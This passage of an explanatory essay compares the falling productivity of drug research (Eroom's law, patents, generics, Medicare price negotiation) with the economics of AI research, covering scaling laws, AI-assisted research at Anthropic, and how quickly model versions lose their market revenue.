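The second cause is the "cautious regulator". Congress tightened drug approval rules in 1962 after thalidomide caused birth defects, and later scandals led to stricter rules. Scannell would now rename this cause, because regulators reflect public expectations and few people would want to return to how doctors experimented on patients in the 1950s. Jackson and colleagues doubt that regulation contributes much, though two of the five worked at the FDA.

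Another cause was companies' habit of adding staff and spending to solve problems, which did not produce more approvals. They did this because research had been profitable for decades and a big budget signalled status. Scannell thinks this habit has probably changed since returns began to fall.

The last cause, "brute-force bias," is the belief that testing more compounds in the laboratory will produce more drugs that work in people. Most drugs that fail in human trials had presumably worked in cells and mice. Scannell's later work suggests that the quality of the laboratory test matters far more than the number of compounds. Raising the correlation between a test's results and the results in patients by 0.1 can do as much good as screening a hundred times as many compounds. But a company that invests in a better test struggles to keep the benefit, because once it publishes early trial results,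 competitors can see which part of the disease the drug acts on and copy the idea.

*AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay in The Century of Biology by an investor in young biotech companies, instead ranks the rising cost of clinical trials first among the causes. It cites George Yancopoulos, co-founder of the drug company Regeneron, who said that a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988 and can now cost $500,000. This partly overlaps with Scannell's explanation, since a drug that is only a little better than an old one needs a larger or longer trial to show the improvement. Jackson and colleagues cite a study of 377 drugs in which average trial time rose from 83.1 months for drugs approved in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months for those approved in the following five years. That 8% increase is too small to explain much of the rise in costs by itself.

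### Drug research since 2010

The decline stopped around 2010. Approvals roughly doubled and now run at about 50 a year, according to The Century of Biology. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars has "bumped around flat" since then. He attributes much of the change to genetics, which lets researchers match a drug to patients who share a faulty gene, often in rare diseases. Each new drug therefore tends to suit fewer patients, so counting patients helped would show less improvement than counting approvals.

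In the early 1960s the drug industry's profits were about twice its research spending. Returns stayed unusually high until around 2000 because higher prices and growing markets made up for the falling number of new drugs per research dollar. After 2000 profits could no longer keep up with research costs, and the industry as a whole now spends more on research than it makes in profit. Investors therefore felt the effects of Eroom's law about fifty years after it began.

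Deloitte also estimates the internal rate of return on late-stage research at the 20 drug companies with the largest research budgets. This is the yearly interest rate at which forecast profits would repay the money spent, including money spent on failures. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* puts the rate at 7.2% in 2014 and 1.2% in 2022, with a recovery to 7.0% since then. Most of the recovery comes from GLP-1 drugs and related treatments for obesity and diabetes.

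| Year | Forecast return, all late-stage drugs | Without GLP-1 and related drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| 2024 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| 2025 | 7.0% | 2.9% |

The median company's return was only 4.0% in 2025. Studies of drug costs usually assume that investors want 7% to 14% a year, so even the average return is at the bottom of that range. These returns depend on sales forecasts. Seventeen of the 20 companies raised their research spending in 2025, while the number of drugs in late-stage development fell by 4.6%.

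### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues looked for the same pattern in other fields. They divided each field's rate of progress by its number of researchers, and found that this measure of research productivity had fallen sharply across many industries and products. Chipmakers, for example, kept Moore's law going for decades by continuing to hire. Doubling the density of transistors came to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

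A field can make steady progress while its research productivity falls if effort grows fast enough. Drug companies also increased their effort, but that only kept approvals roughly level. Scannell thinks the hard part is finding out which ideas work in patients, and then making money from a drug that competes with cheap generics. He doesn't think companies ran out of ideas, since there are many unused biological targets and a practically unlimited number of possible compounds.

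### What scaling laws predict

In AI, the clearest evidence of diminishing returns comes from scaling laws. Jared Kaplan and colleagues documented that as a lab trains larger models on more data, the models' prediction error falls along a smooth curve. In simplified form,

*L* = *A* × *C*^(−*α*),

where *L* is the error in predicting the next fragment of text, *C* is the amount of computing used in training, and *A* and *α* are constants estimated from experiments.

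If *α* is 0.05, cutting the error by 10% takes 8.2 times as much computing, because (1 ÷ 0.9)^(1 ÷ 0.05) = 8.2. Each further 10% cut multiplies the computing by 8.2 again, so after three cuts the error is 27% lower and the lab is using more than 550 times as much computing as at the start. A lab that increased its training computing by a factor of 4.5 every year would get one such cut about every 17 months. Like chipmakers, it would have to keep increasing its inputs just to improve at a constant rate.

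The equation describes prediction error, which doesn't translate directly into what a model can do. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* uses test scores instead, and argues that abilities have flattened as costs have risen. Scores on many language tests rose by 20 to 60 percentage points from GPT-2 to GPT-3. By the paper's account, they rose by only 15 to 20 points on major tests from GPT-3 to GPT-4, at well over ten times the training cost. But that comparison starts from the scores of GPT-3.5, a later and better version of GPT-3, so the full gain was larger. Scores also can't go above 100%, so gains in percentage points have to shrink as models improve. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored about 70% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so the share of wrong answers fell by more than half. On a coding test, the score rose from 48% to 67%, and the share of failures fell by over a third.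 These are large improvements, but they are little evidence of whether the extra cost was worthwhile.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* also argues that extra spending buys labs a smaller lead over open-weight models. That may be true, but it concerns who benefits from research, and a competitor catching up faster doesn't make the original research less productive.

### What offsets the scaling laws

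A scaling law assumes that the training method stays the same. Labs also look for better methods, which Anthropic calls compute multipliers. A method with a multiplier of two improves a model as much as doubling the computing would. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found one of the best-known improvements, a better way to divide computing between the size of a model and the amount of training text. They recommended about 20 tokens of text for each model parameter. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about 22. It also activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the computing needed for each training step.

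Computing has become cheaper too. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* cites estimates that training computing grew four to five times a year, compared with the factor of 2.4 for the cost of final runs. If both figures are right, labs got roughly twice as much computing for their money each year.

New kinds of training can also start a new curve. In late 2024, labs began releasing reasoning models, which are trained with much more reinforcement learning and work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares these with earlier models on four measures. On three, the best explanation was a sudden jump for reasoning models followed by improvement two to three times as fast as before. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI cautions that several things changed at about the same time,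 including how much computing power models use to answer, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the gains.

METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times how long skilled people need for each task and finds the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. METR had earlier estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated data, estimated that it was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every three and a half months. The analysis forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Labs could increase reinforcement learning quickly because it started from a small share of their computing, but once it takes up a large share, it can't grow much faster than the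 total budget.

### AI that does AI research

Since that forecast, labs have also started raising research output by having AI do more of the research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

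The published evidence is mostly an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. That might mean that earlier scores understated Anthropic's progress, or that its models are less tuned to tests than its competitors' are. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

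Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR says that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. However, METR took no payment from Anthropic, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further.

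Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the most detailed account of what doubling the rate of capability growth implies. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She treats a model's capability as training compute multiplied by compute multipliers. If compute grows at a rate *a* and the multipliers at a rate *m*, capability grows at *a* + *m*. To double that rate without adding compute any faster, a lab needs the multipliers to grow at *a* + 2*m*, which is 2 + *a*/*m* times their old rate. If *a* is between half of *m* and equal to *m*, the multipliers have to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, which matches Cotra's estimate. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

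Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so progress on the multipliers rises with the square root of each. Making that progress two to three times as fast with the same computing for experiments takes four to nine times as much labor. She raises this to about ten times because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic employees have informally reported.

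The result depends heavily on the assumed split between labor and experiments. If labor accounted for two-thirds of progress, three to five times as much labor would be enough, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If it accounted for one-third, the lab would need 8 to 27 times as much. Both cases imply that research labor grew much faster than progress. On Cotra's figures, ten times the labor doubled the pace, so progress per unit of labor fell by about four-fifths. Bloom and his colleagues found the same pattern in chips, where progress depended on adding researchers. AI now supplies much of the extra labor, and a lab can add it faster than it can hire people.

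Sequencing DNA and screening compounds became many times more efficient, but the number of new drugs per research dollar fell because companies still had to test drugs in people, which remained slow and expensive. AI labs can test many ideas on a computer within hours or days, so cheaper research labor should help them more than cheaper tools helped drug companies. But the computing they need for experiments limits them, as clinical trials limit drug companies. Scannell suggests that when some steps of research become cheap, much of the gain may go to whoever controls the remaining bottleneck. In AI, that could be the companies that make and rent out chips.

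Measuring progress is also getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found this in November when they tested public models for METR on abilities that matter to AI research, as reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. When models get nearly every answer right, a test can't record further improvement, so its scores level off even if progress hasn't slowed. New drugs don't have this limit, because researchers can almost always compare them with the best existing treatment, even if the difference is small.

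### Old drugs and old models

The argument that AI research will see diminishing returns, as drug research has, is based on the "better than the Beatles" problem, in which new drugs have to compete with older ones. A frontier lab likewise has to compete with existing models, including its own earlier versions and the cheap open-weight models that businesses already use for routine work.

The pharmaceutical analogy is weakest on diminishing returns, because a better general-purpose model can enlarge its own market. A drug usually treats one disease, and once a cheap drug treats it well, a new one can improve little. A model that can handle a task lasting a day can do work that a model limited to an hour could not do at any price, so its maker can sell it for new uses as well as in competition with the old model.

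Obesity drugs' share of the sales that Deloitte forecast for drugs in late-stage development rose from 1% in 2022 to about 25% in 2025. One new class of drug created most of the obesity market and raised the companies' average return, while returns on all other drugs fell. AI revenue could become similarly concentrated in a few uses, in which case strong total growth would hide weak returns on the rest.

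For now, revenue is growing quickly. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025, and an annualized 8 in early 2026. He thinks revenue probably understates the value of the models because competition from open models keeps prices down.

The acceleration is partly due to the faster-growing company making up a larger share of combined revenue each year. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing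 at that rate once it earns most of the revenue.

By some measures, revenue has still grown faster than spending. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing, which includes the cost of serving customers, has grown about fourfold a year, less than half as fast as its revenue. At OpenAI the two have grown at similar rates. These figures don't show how much revenue came from new research, since customers are also still finding uses for abilities that older models already had.

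### What a decline would look like

Whether AI research is already becoming less productive depends on how one measures its output. Bloom and his colleagues measure the productivity of chip research by dividing the speed of progress by spending. By that method, if Anthropic's computing bill grows fourfold in a year while its pace of improvement doubles, progress per dollar halves, a decline that took drug companies nine years. But if output is measured by the length of the tasks that models can do, and that length grows tenfold in the same year, output per dollar rises by a factor of 2.5.

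A decline like the one in drug research would have to last for years and appear at several labs. One sign would be slower improvement on tests that models are still far from solving, while research spending kept rising after inflation. Slower growth in compute multipliers would be more worrying if AI were doing a larger share of the research, because it would suggest that experiments had become the bottleneck. A smaller gain on a nearly solved test, one disappointing model, or a more expensive training run wouldn't be enough to show such a decline.

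The closest parallel to Scannell's explanation would appear in sales. Customers would keep their old models when a better one came out, and the new model would mostly be used for work the old one already did. Revenue per research dollar would fall from one generation to the next, even if the models kept improving. Investors might not notice for some time. Drug research stayed profitable for decades while its productivity fell.

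## How patents pay for drug research

Drug companies can charge far more for a new drug than it costs to make because patents keep copies off the market. Chandra, Drum and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Comprehensive measurement of biopharmaceutical R&D investment* that drug companies worldwide took in $1,022 billion in 2021 and invested $276 billion in research, or 27 cents per dollar of revenue. Johnson & Johnson funded the study, and the industry benefits from a high figure, but the data came from financial statements and records of investment deals. Only 583 of the 4,191 companies had drugs to sell. Investors paid for research at the others in the hope of patent-protected sales later.

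### What exclusivity buys and what it costs

Suppose a million people could benefit from a new drug, and the most they would pay for a year's supply ranges evenly from nothing to $1,000. The pills cost almost nothing to make. If anyone may copy the drug, competition drives its price down to almost nothing too. Every patient gets it, but the company that paid for the trials never recovers that money.

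If only that company may sell the drug, it earns the most by charging $500. Half a million people buy it, bringing in $250 million a year. The other half million go without, though treating them would cost almost nothing. They would have paid $250 each on average, so their loss comes to $125 million a year. Economists call this a deadweight loss because it benefits no one else.

If the company earns *π* a year for *T* years of protected sales, and *r* is its yearly cost of capital, those sales are worth

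*π* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*T*)) ÷ *r*

on the day of launch. The company will develop the drug only if that is at least the capitalised cost. At 10.5%, nine years of sales are worth $1.41 billion, almost exactly what the hypothetical company spent per success. A drug with the same sales that cost $2 billion would need a little over 18 years. No patent could pay for one that cost $2.4 billion, because even sales that went on forever would be worth only $2.38 billion.

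In 1969 the economist William Nordhaus analyzed the choice of patent length as a trade-off. A longer patent leads companies to develop drugs that a shorter one wouldn't pay for, but it also keeps prices high for longer on drugs they would have developed anyway. Extending protection from nine years to 18 or 19 makes the $2 billion drug worth developing, but patients who need the $1.42 billion drug then wait more than nine extra years for cheap copies.

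Later years of patent protection are also a less efficient incentive. Profits from the tenth year of sales are worth $92 million to the company at launch, and profits from the twentieth only $34 million. Patients who go without the drug lose $125 million in either year. If society discounts the future at 3%, that loss is equivalent to $93 million at launch for the tenth year and $69 million for the twentieth. Each dollar of incentive therefore costs society about twice as much in the twentieth year as in the tenth.

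In rich countries, insurers and governments pay for most drugs, so people pay for high prices partly through premiums and taxes, and some patients have their access limited by their insurers. In *Sustainable rare diseases business and drug access*, Rollet, Lemoine and Dunoyer (2013), who worked for the drug company GSK, found that the first treatments for rare diseases other than cancer cost an average of €200,000 per patient a year in five large European countries. They argue that health systems can afford this because so few patients need the drugs.

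### From filing to the first generic

By mxschons's estimates, animal testing and the three trial phases take about 11 of a patent's 20 years. That leaves about nine years of protected sales, minus the FDA's review time.

Congress restored some of the lost time in 1984 with the Hatch-Waxman Act, which lets a company extend a drug's patent by half a year for every year of trials. The extension cannot exceed five years or leave the drug with more than 14 years of protection after approval. In this case it adds about four years, for a total of around 13.

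The FDA also grants periods of exclusivity that don't depend on a patent. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) lists them.

| What the company brings to the FDA | Exclusivity |
|---|---|
| Drug with a new active ingredient | 5 years |
| New use for an existing drug | 3 years |
| Drug for a rare disease | 7 years |
| Biologic, a drug made in living cells | 12 years |
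| Studies in children | 6 months |

These periods mostly overlap with the patent, so they matter most for drugs that reach the market with little patent life left. Companies also file later patents on doses, coatings and new uses, which can delay generics after the first patent ends.

Once generics enter, their price depends on how many companies make them. The FDA found in 2019 that a single generic maker charged 39% less than the original brand price. The price was 54% lower with two makers, 79% lower with four, and over 95% lower with six or more. Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor lost its protection from generic competition in the United States in November 2011. Its worldwide sales fell from $9.6 billion that year to $3.9 billion the next.

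### Larger markets and new drugs

If companies fund research because they expect protected sales, they should develop more drugs where they expect to sell more. This is hard to test because a good new drug also creates sales. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), the economists Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem by using changes in market size caused by the aging of the US population, which drug companies don't control.

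"Market Size in Innovation" (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) divided prescription drugs into 33 categories and used a survey from the late 1990s to work out how much each age group spent on each. It held those spending patterns fixed and let only the age groups' incomes change between 1970 and 2000. As the baby boomers reached middle age, the potential market shrank for drugs used by the young and grew for drugs used by the middle-aged. Approvals shifted the same way, with a 1% increase in the potential market leading to about 4% more new non-generic drugs and 4–6% more drugs with a new active ingredient.

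The 4% figure overstates how strongly companies respond to sales because it is based on the market growth that population and income changes alone would produce. Actual sales rose by about 4% for every 1% of that growth, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to sales.

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker response in sales data from 14 countries between 1997 and 2007. They predicted each market's size from population, national income and deaths from the relevant diseases, to separate the effect of sales on research from the effect of research on sales. On average, a market 10% larger had 2.3% more drugs with new active ingredients. One additional drug required about $2.5 billion in extra lifetime revenue, more than four times what an average drug earned.

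They checked this against the cost of a drug, which they put at $800 million to $1 billion. If production, distribution and marketing take half of revenue, a company needs to sell $1.6–2 billion worth of a drug to break even, which is not far below $2.5 billion. But the estimate depends on the method, and their other calculations gave increases of 0.3% to 3.2% for a market 10% larger.

Dubois and colleagues reject the 4% response because it would mean that each additional drug costs less to develop. This objection is weaker if Acemoglu and Linn's result is restated as a 1% response to actual sales. Even then, the two estimates differ by a factor of about four, and they cover different markets and periods.

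The number of new drugs may plausibly grow more slowly than the market because drugs for the same disease share patients and push each other's prices down. In Dubois and colleagues' simplest model, the number of drugs a market can support rises with the square root of the number of patients, so four times as many patients support only twice as many drugs. Companies may also spend more on each drug in a large market, or have to try harder ideas once they have used the easy ones.

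*The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, a USC Schaeffer Center review of this research, finds that each 1% change in US revenue typically changes innovation by 0.25% to 1.5% in the long run. A 10% cut in expected revenue would then reduce innovation, measured in clinical trials or approvals, by 2.5% to 15%. Counting drugs doesn't show how much patients would lose, since companies might give up the least useful ones.

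### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

A fixed patent term is worth less for a drug that takes longer to test. Budish, Roin and Williams looked for this effect in cancer research. Companies there usually have to show that a drug helps patients live longer, which takes more time when patients already survive for years. For example, a private company paid for a three-year trial of a prostate cancer treatment in patients with advanced disease, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients with early disease.

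"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research? Evidence from Cancer Clinical Trials" uses a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011, matched with survival records for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. About 10% of patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body survived for five years, and nearly 12,000 trials enrolled such patients. About 70% of patients with localized tumors survived for five years, and around 6,000 trials enrolled them. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Overall, a 10-percentage-point higher survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

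This pattern could arise even if patents don't distort research, because early cancers may offer fewer scientific opportunities and society also prefers quick results. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at blood cancers, for which the FDA accepts measurements of blood and bone marrow as evidence that a drug works. Trials for these cancers can be short even if patients live for years, and blood cancers with higher survival rates did not have fewer trials. They also compared public and private funding. Each 10-percentage-point increase in survival was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded trials.

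They estimate that if trials for other cancers had been as short as those for blood cancers, US patients diagnosed in 2003 would have gained 890,000 years of life. At $100,000 per year of life, that gain is worth $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion.

Applied Clinical Trials' *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* objects that the registry contains a biased sample of the trials in a larger government database. The bias would undermine the main result if the missing trials mostly involved patients with good chances of survival. The comparison of public and private funding is less reliable, because about half the trials in the registry don't list a sponsor.

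The study also can't separate the effect of patents from the effect of managers' impatience. A manager under pressure to show quick results would avoid an 18-year trial even if the patent lasted 50 years. Budish and colleagues acknowledge that economists have found little evidence that stronger patents increase research spending in general. They think patents matter more for drugs, partly because making a generic costs so little compared with developing the original drug.

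If patents are the cause, starting the protection period at approval would help, and under their model, drugs that took longer to develop should get longer protection after launch. A company only takes on a slow project if the drug looks very valuable, so an extra year of protection for slow projects is more likely to lead to a valuable drug.

### Medicare price negotiation

The Inflation Reduction Act, a US law passed in 2022, offers a new test of how companies respond to lower revenue. It lets Medicare, the public insurance program for Americans over 65, negotiate the prices of some of the drugs it spends most on. Medicare can select small-molecule drugs, which are mostly pills, after seven years and biologics after 11, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds Postapproval Cancer Trials Fell After Inflation Reduction Act*. Vogel puts the exemption at nine and 13 years because a negotiated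 price takes effect two years after selection.

The law works somewhat like a shorter patent for part of the market. In the hypothetical example, 13 years of protected sales are worth $1.73 billion at launch, and the last four of those years account for $320 million. If Medicare bought half of the drug and halved the price it paid after year nine, the company would lose $80 million, or about 5% of the value at launch.

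The first ten negotiated prices took effect on January 1, 2026, for drugs including the blood thinner Eliquis and the diabetes drug Januvia, according to KFF's *Key Facts About Medicare Drug Price Negotiation*. Medicare has selected 15 more drugs for 2027 and another 15 for 2028, according to Milliman's *Medicare drug price negotiation* (2026). Kesselheim (2025), a professor at Harvard Medical School, told Congress that the first round cut prices by 39–57%. The net savings are smaller because Medicare already received large rebates. Government estimates cited in ISPOR's *The Inflation Reduction Act and Medicare Drug Pricing* suggest that the new prices would have lowered net spending in 2023 by 22%, or $6 billion. The Inflation Reduction Act also caps patients' own yearly spending on prescriptions, and Brookings (2026) notes that more affordable drugs increase demand, which recovers some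 of the lost revenue.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2023) estimated that the law would lead to 13 fewer new drugs over 30 years, which is less than 1% of the total at about 50 approvals a year. CBO also modeled an earlier bill with much deeper price cuts, which would have reduced companies' expected returns by 15–25%. It projected that this bill would reduce the number of new drugs by 0.5% in the first decade, 5% in the second and 8% in the third, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. The effect grows slowly because companies have already spent much of the money for drugs in late trials, so they still have reason to finish them.

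FREOPP's *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Is Having a Minimal Impact on Pharma R&D* estimates that the first round of negotiation will save $18.6 billion through 2033 and result in 0.62 fewer new drugs, which the think tank calls an upper bound. Dubois and colleagues' figure of $2.5 billion per drug, about $3.8 billion after inflation, implies a loss of roughly five drugs. This rough calculation suggests that 0.62 is too low to be an upper bound.

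By 2026, researchers could also see what companies had done since the law passed. On the Health Affairs podcast *A Health Podyssey*, So-Yeon Kang of Georgetown University described her study of trials started between 2015 and 2024. The number of new trials remained stable across the industry, apart from fluctuations during the pandemic. Companies with drugs in negotiation started fewer trials, and other companies made up the difference. The lower prices had not yet taken effect, so Kang thinks the affected companies were responding to forecasts of lower revenue.

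Other evidence suggests that companies are testing existing drugs less. *Do Early Signals Persist* (National Pharmaceutical Council, 2026) reports a sustained fall in company-funded trials of approved drugs. In the council's earlier study of cancer drugs, these trials fell by 40% overall, by 45.3% for small molecules and by 32.5% for biologics (McCool, *National Pharmaceutical Council study reveals post-approval oncology trials fall*). Drug companies fund the council, but its findings are compatible with Kang's. The time before price negotiation is counted from a drug's first FDA approval, so a company that tests a new use several years later has little time left to sell the drug at full price, while a company starting work on a new drug will have the whole period.

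Evidence on investment in young companies is mixed. In a preprint, Bowen found that early-stage investment in small-molecule drugs had fallen 70% since the law passed, in a sample of companies worth less than $2 billion. CBO has seen no systematic fall in the share of venture capital that goes to drug companies. Both findings could be true if investors moved money from small-molecule drugs to biologics, which the law treats more generously.

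Researchers at Bentley University found that the drugs subject to Medicare price negotiation bring in only about 10% of their makers' revenue and had already earned margins of 2.3 to 4.4 times their development costs, as Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports. They conclude that negotiation is unlikely to hurt innovation. But Medicare picks drugs with high sales, and companies also need those drugs to make up for disappointing ones. In July 2025 Congress exempted more rare-disease drugs from negotiation or delayed it, which CBO estimates will cost Medicare $8.8 billion, according to KFF's *People with Medicare Will Face Higher Costs for Some Orphan Drugs*. The change protects the incentive to develop such drugs, but patients who already take them will pay more.

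### Competition between patented drugs

A patent keeps others from selling the same molecule, but not from treating the same disease with a different one. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a much broader claim by the drug company Amgen, which had described 26 antibodies that lower cholesterol by blocking a particular protein and wanted to patent all antibodies that work the same way. The court ruled that Amgen had not taught others how to make the whole group.

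The best-known example of a successful latecomer is atorvastatin, which Pfizer sold as Lipitor. Statins lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme that the liver uses to make it. Merck launched the first US statin, lovastatin, in 1987, and three more followed before atorvastatin arrived in 1997. In a trial published the next year, 10 milligrams of atorvastatin lowered LDL, the harmful type of cholesterol, by 38%, compared with 28% for the same dose of Merck's newer statin, simvastatin. By 2006 Lipitor had annual sales of almost $13 billion.

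Dubois and colleagues think several drugs in the same class can sell at once because they differ in their side effects and in how well they work for different patients. They therefore consider it unrealistic to model the market as Acemoglu and Linn do, with the company that has the best drug in a category taking all sales until someone develops a better one. Statins fit Dubois and colleagues' description better. Merck's simvastatin still brought in more than $4 billion in 2005, the year before generics entered in the United States.

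Weight-loss drugs are a more recent example. Novo Nordisk's semaglutide, sold for obesity as Wegovy, won FDA approval for that use in 2021. Eli Lilly's tirzepatide, sold for obesity as Zepbound, followed in 2023. Semaglutide imitates a gut hormone that reduces appetite, and tirzepatide also acts on the receptor for a second hormone. In a direct comparison that Lilly funded, patients lost 20.2% of their weight over 72 weeks on tirzepatide and 13.7% on semaglutide. In the third quarter of 2025, tirzepatide was the world's best-selling drug, with sales of $10.1 billion across obesity and diabetes.

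The competition lowered prices years before Novo Nordisk's main US patent was due to expire. Wegovy had a list price of $1,349 a month, but in 2025 Novo Nordisk cut the price for patients who pay for it themselves to $499, and later to $349. A patent can therefore restrict access less than in the example of a single seller, and also reward research less. Cheap older drugs have a similar effect. Dubois and colleagues cite a 2009 news report on Uloric, the first new gout drug in over 40 years, which cost at least $4.50 a day when the usual treatment, a generic version of a different drug, cost 10 to 50 cents.

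Frontier labs compete in much the same way, with different models that can do similar work. But a rival drug has to pass its own trials, so the leader often keeps the market for years after everyone knows which part of the disease to target. Chemists at the drug company Parke-Davis first made atorvastatin in 1985, 12 years before patients could buy it. The slow trials that use up much of a drug's patent also protect it from competitors. AI labs lack this protection because a rival can release a competing model as soon as it has finished training and testing it.

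## How fast an AI model loses its market value

A lab can patent a particular training technique but not the ability to write code or summarize a contract, so patents don't stop competitors from building models that do the same work. Labs rely on weaker kinds of protection, and sales data now show roughly how long these last.

### Protection without a patent

A drug company has to sell its molecule, so any chemist can buy a pill and analyze it. An AI lab that keeps its weights on its own servers sells only the model's answers, which reveal much less about how the lab produced them. In the United States, the lab can sue under trade-secret law if people steal its code or weights or take them to a competitor. Unlike a patent, trade-secret law doesn't protect the lab against a competitor that finds the same method independently or works it out by studying a lawfully obtained product.

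Labs also have terms of use that generally forbid customers to train competing models on the answers they buy. But these terms bind only the people who agreed to them, and a lab may struggle to enforce them against a developer in another country.

Computing capacity keeps out competitors that can't afford it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that this barrier has fallen, because the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent under $6 million to train R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. That figure covers little more than a final training run, so it leaves out most of what a competitor would have to spend. The paper argues more convincingly that data doesn't keep competitors out, since labs train mainly on public web pages, books and code, which any well-equipped team can collect.

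Switching is also costly for customers, who have to test the new model on their own work and adapt their software. Some buyers also care about a supplier's reputation and paperwork. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models usually come with security audits, compliance with US health-privacy rules and an option under which the supplier keeps no customer data. In Mozilla's developer survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to a lack of tools rather than the models' abilities.

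A lab's remaining protection is having a better model than anyone else. Every release by a competitor weakens it, especially if the competitor publishes the weights.

Competitors can also learn from the model itself through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, without seeing the weights. Tunguz reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract knowledge from Claude, and that OpenAI made similar accusations to Congress. Both companies would benefit from restrictions on these competitors, and the accusations alone don't establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from copying.

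### Measuring the decline

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measured how quickly model versions lose their earning power, a loss economists call economic depreciation. A machine loses value partly through wear, but a model's weights don't wear out. A version gives the same quality of answer a year after release, so it loses value only because customers can buy something better or cheaper.

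The data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Customers can switch models by changing one line of text in their software. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed weekly sales from 437 archived copies of the site's rankings, and used OpenRouter's data feed for the most recent months. They added prices and test scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organization. Because the tests changed over the years, they used model versions scored on both old and new tests to put every version on one scale of capability. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026.

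A version's revenue share in a given week is its tokens multiplied by its list price, divided by all paid revenue on the marketplace. The closest analysis covers 62 frontier versions, meaning those whose capability on release was in the top tenth of the versions then on sale. The count starts in the fourth week, since customers take time to adopt a new version. Twelve weeks later, the median frontier version had lost half of its revenue share. After 20 weeks it had lost three quarters, and after a year it had about 4% left.

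OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, reached 18% of revenue and fell below 1% within a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of revenue in early 2025, but fell to about a fifth within a month of Anthropic releasing a newer version.

Price cuts contributed almost nothing to the loss of market value. Developers changed the list prices of closed versions in fewer than 5% of months, so a version typically lost value because customers left while its price stayed the same. Each new version offered more for the money, so the price of a given level of capability still fell by about 71% a year.

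A drug can sell well until its patent ends, as Lipitor did for 14 years, but a model version earns most of its money early. Zhang and colleagues found that labs announce a version's retirement a median of 11 months after release. By then the version has fallen to 2.5% of its peak share and has earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on the marketplace. The lab stops serving it about five months later.

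Zhang and colleagues' central estimate is that frontier versions lose about 96% of their value a year. The study gives this as a fall of 3.2 log points, meaning that the natural logarithm of the value falls by 3.2. That leaves e^(−3.2), or about 4%, of the starting value. Their other measures range from 91% to 97% a year (2.4 to 3.6 log points). By comparison, US national accounts use assumed depreciation rates of 16–22% a year for business research in the industries where AI developers would belong.

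### Why versions lose customers

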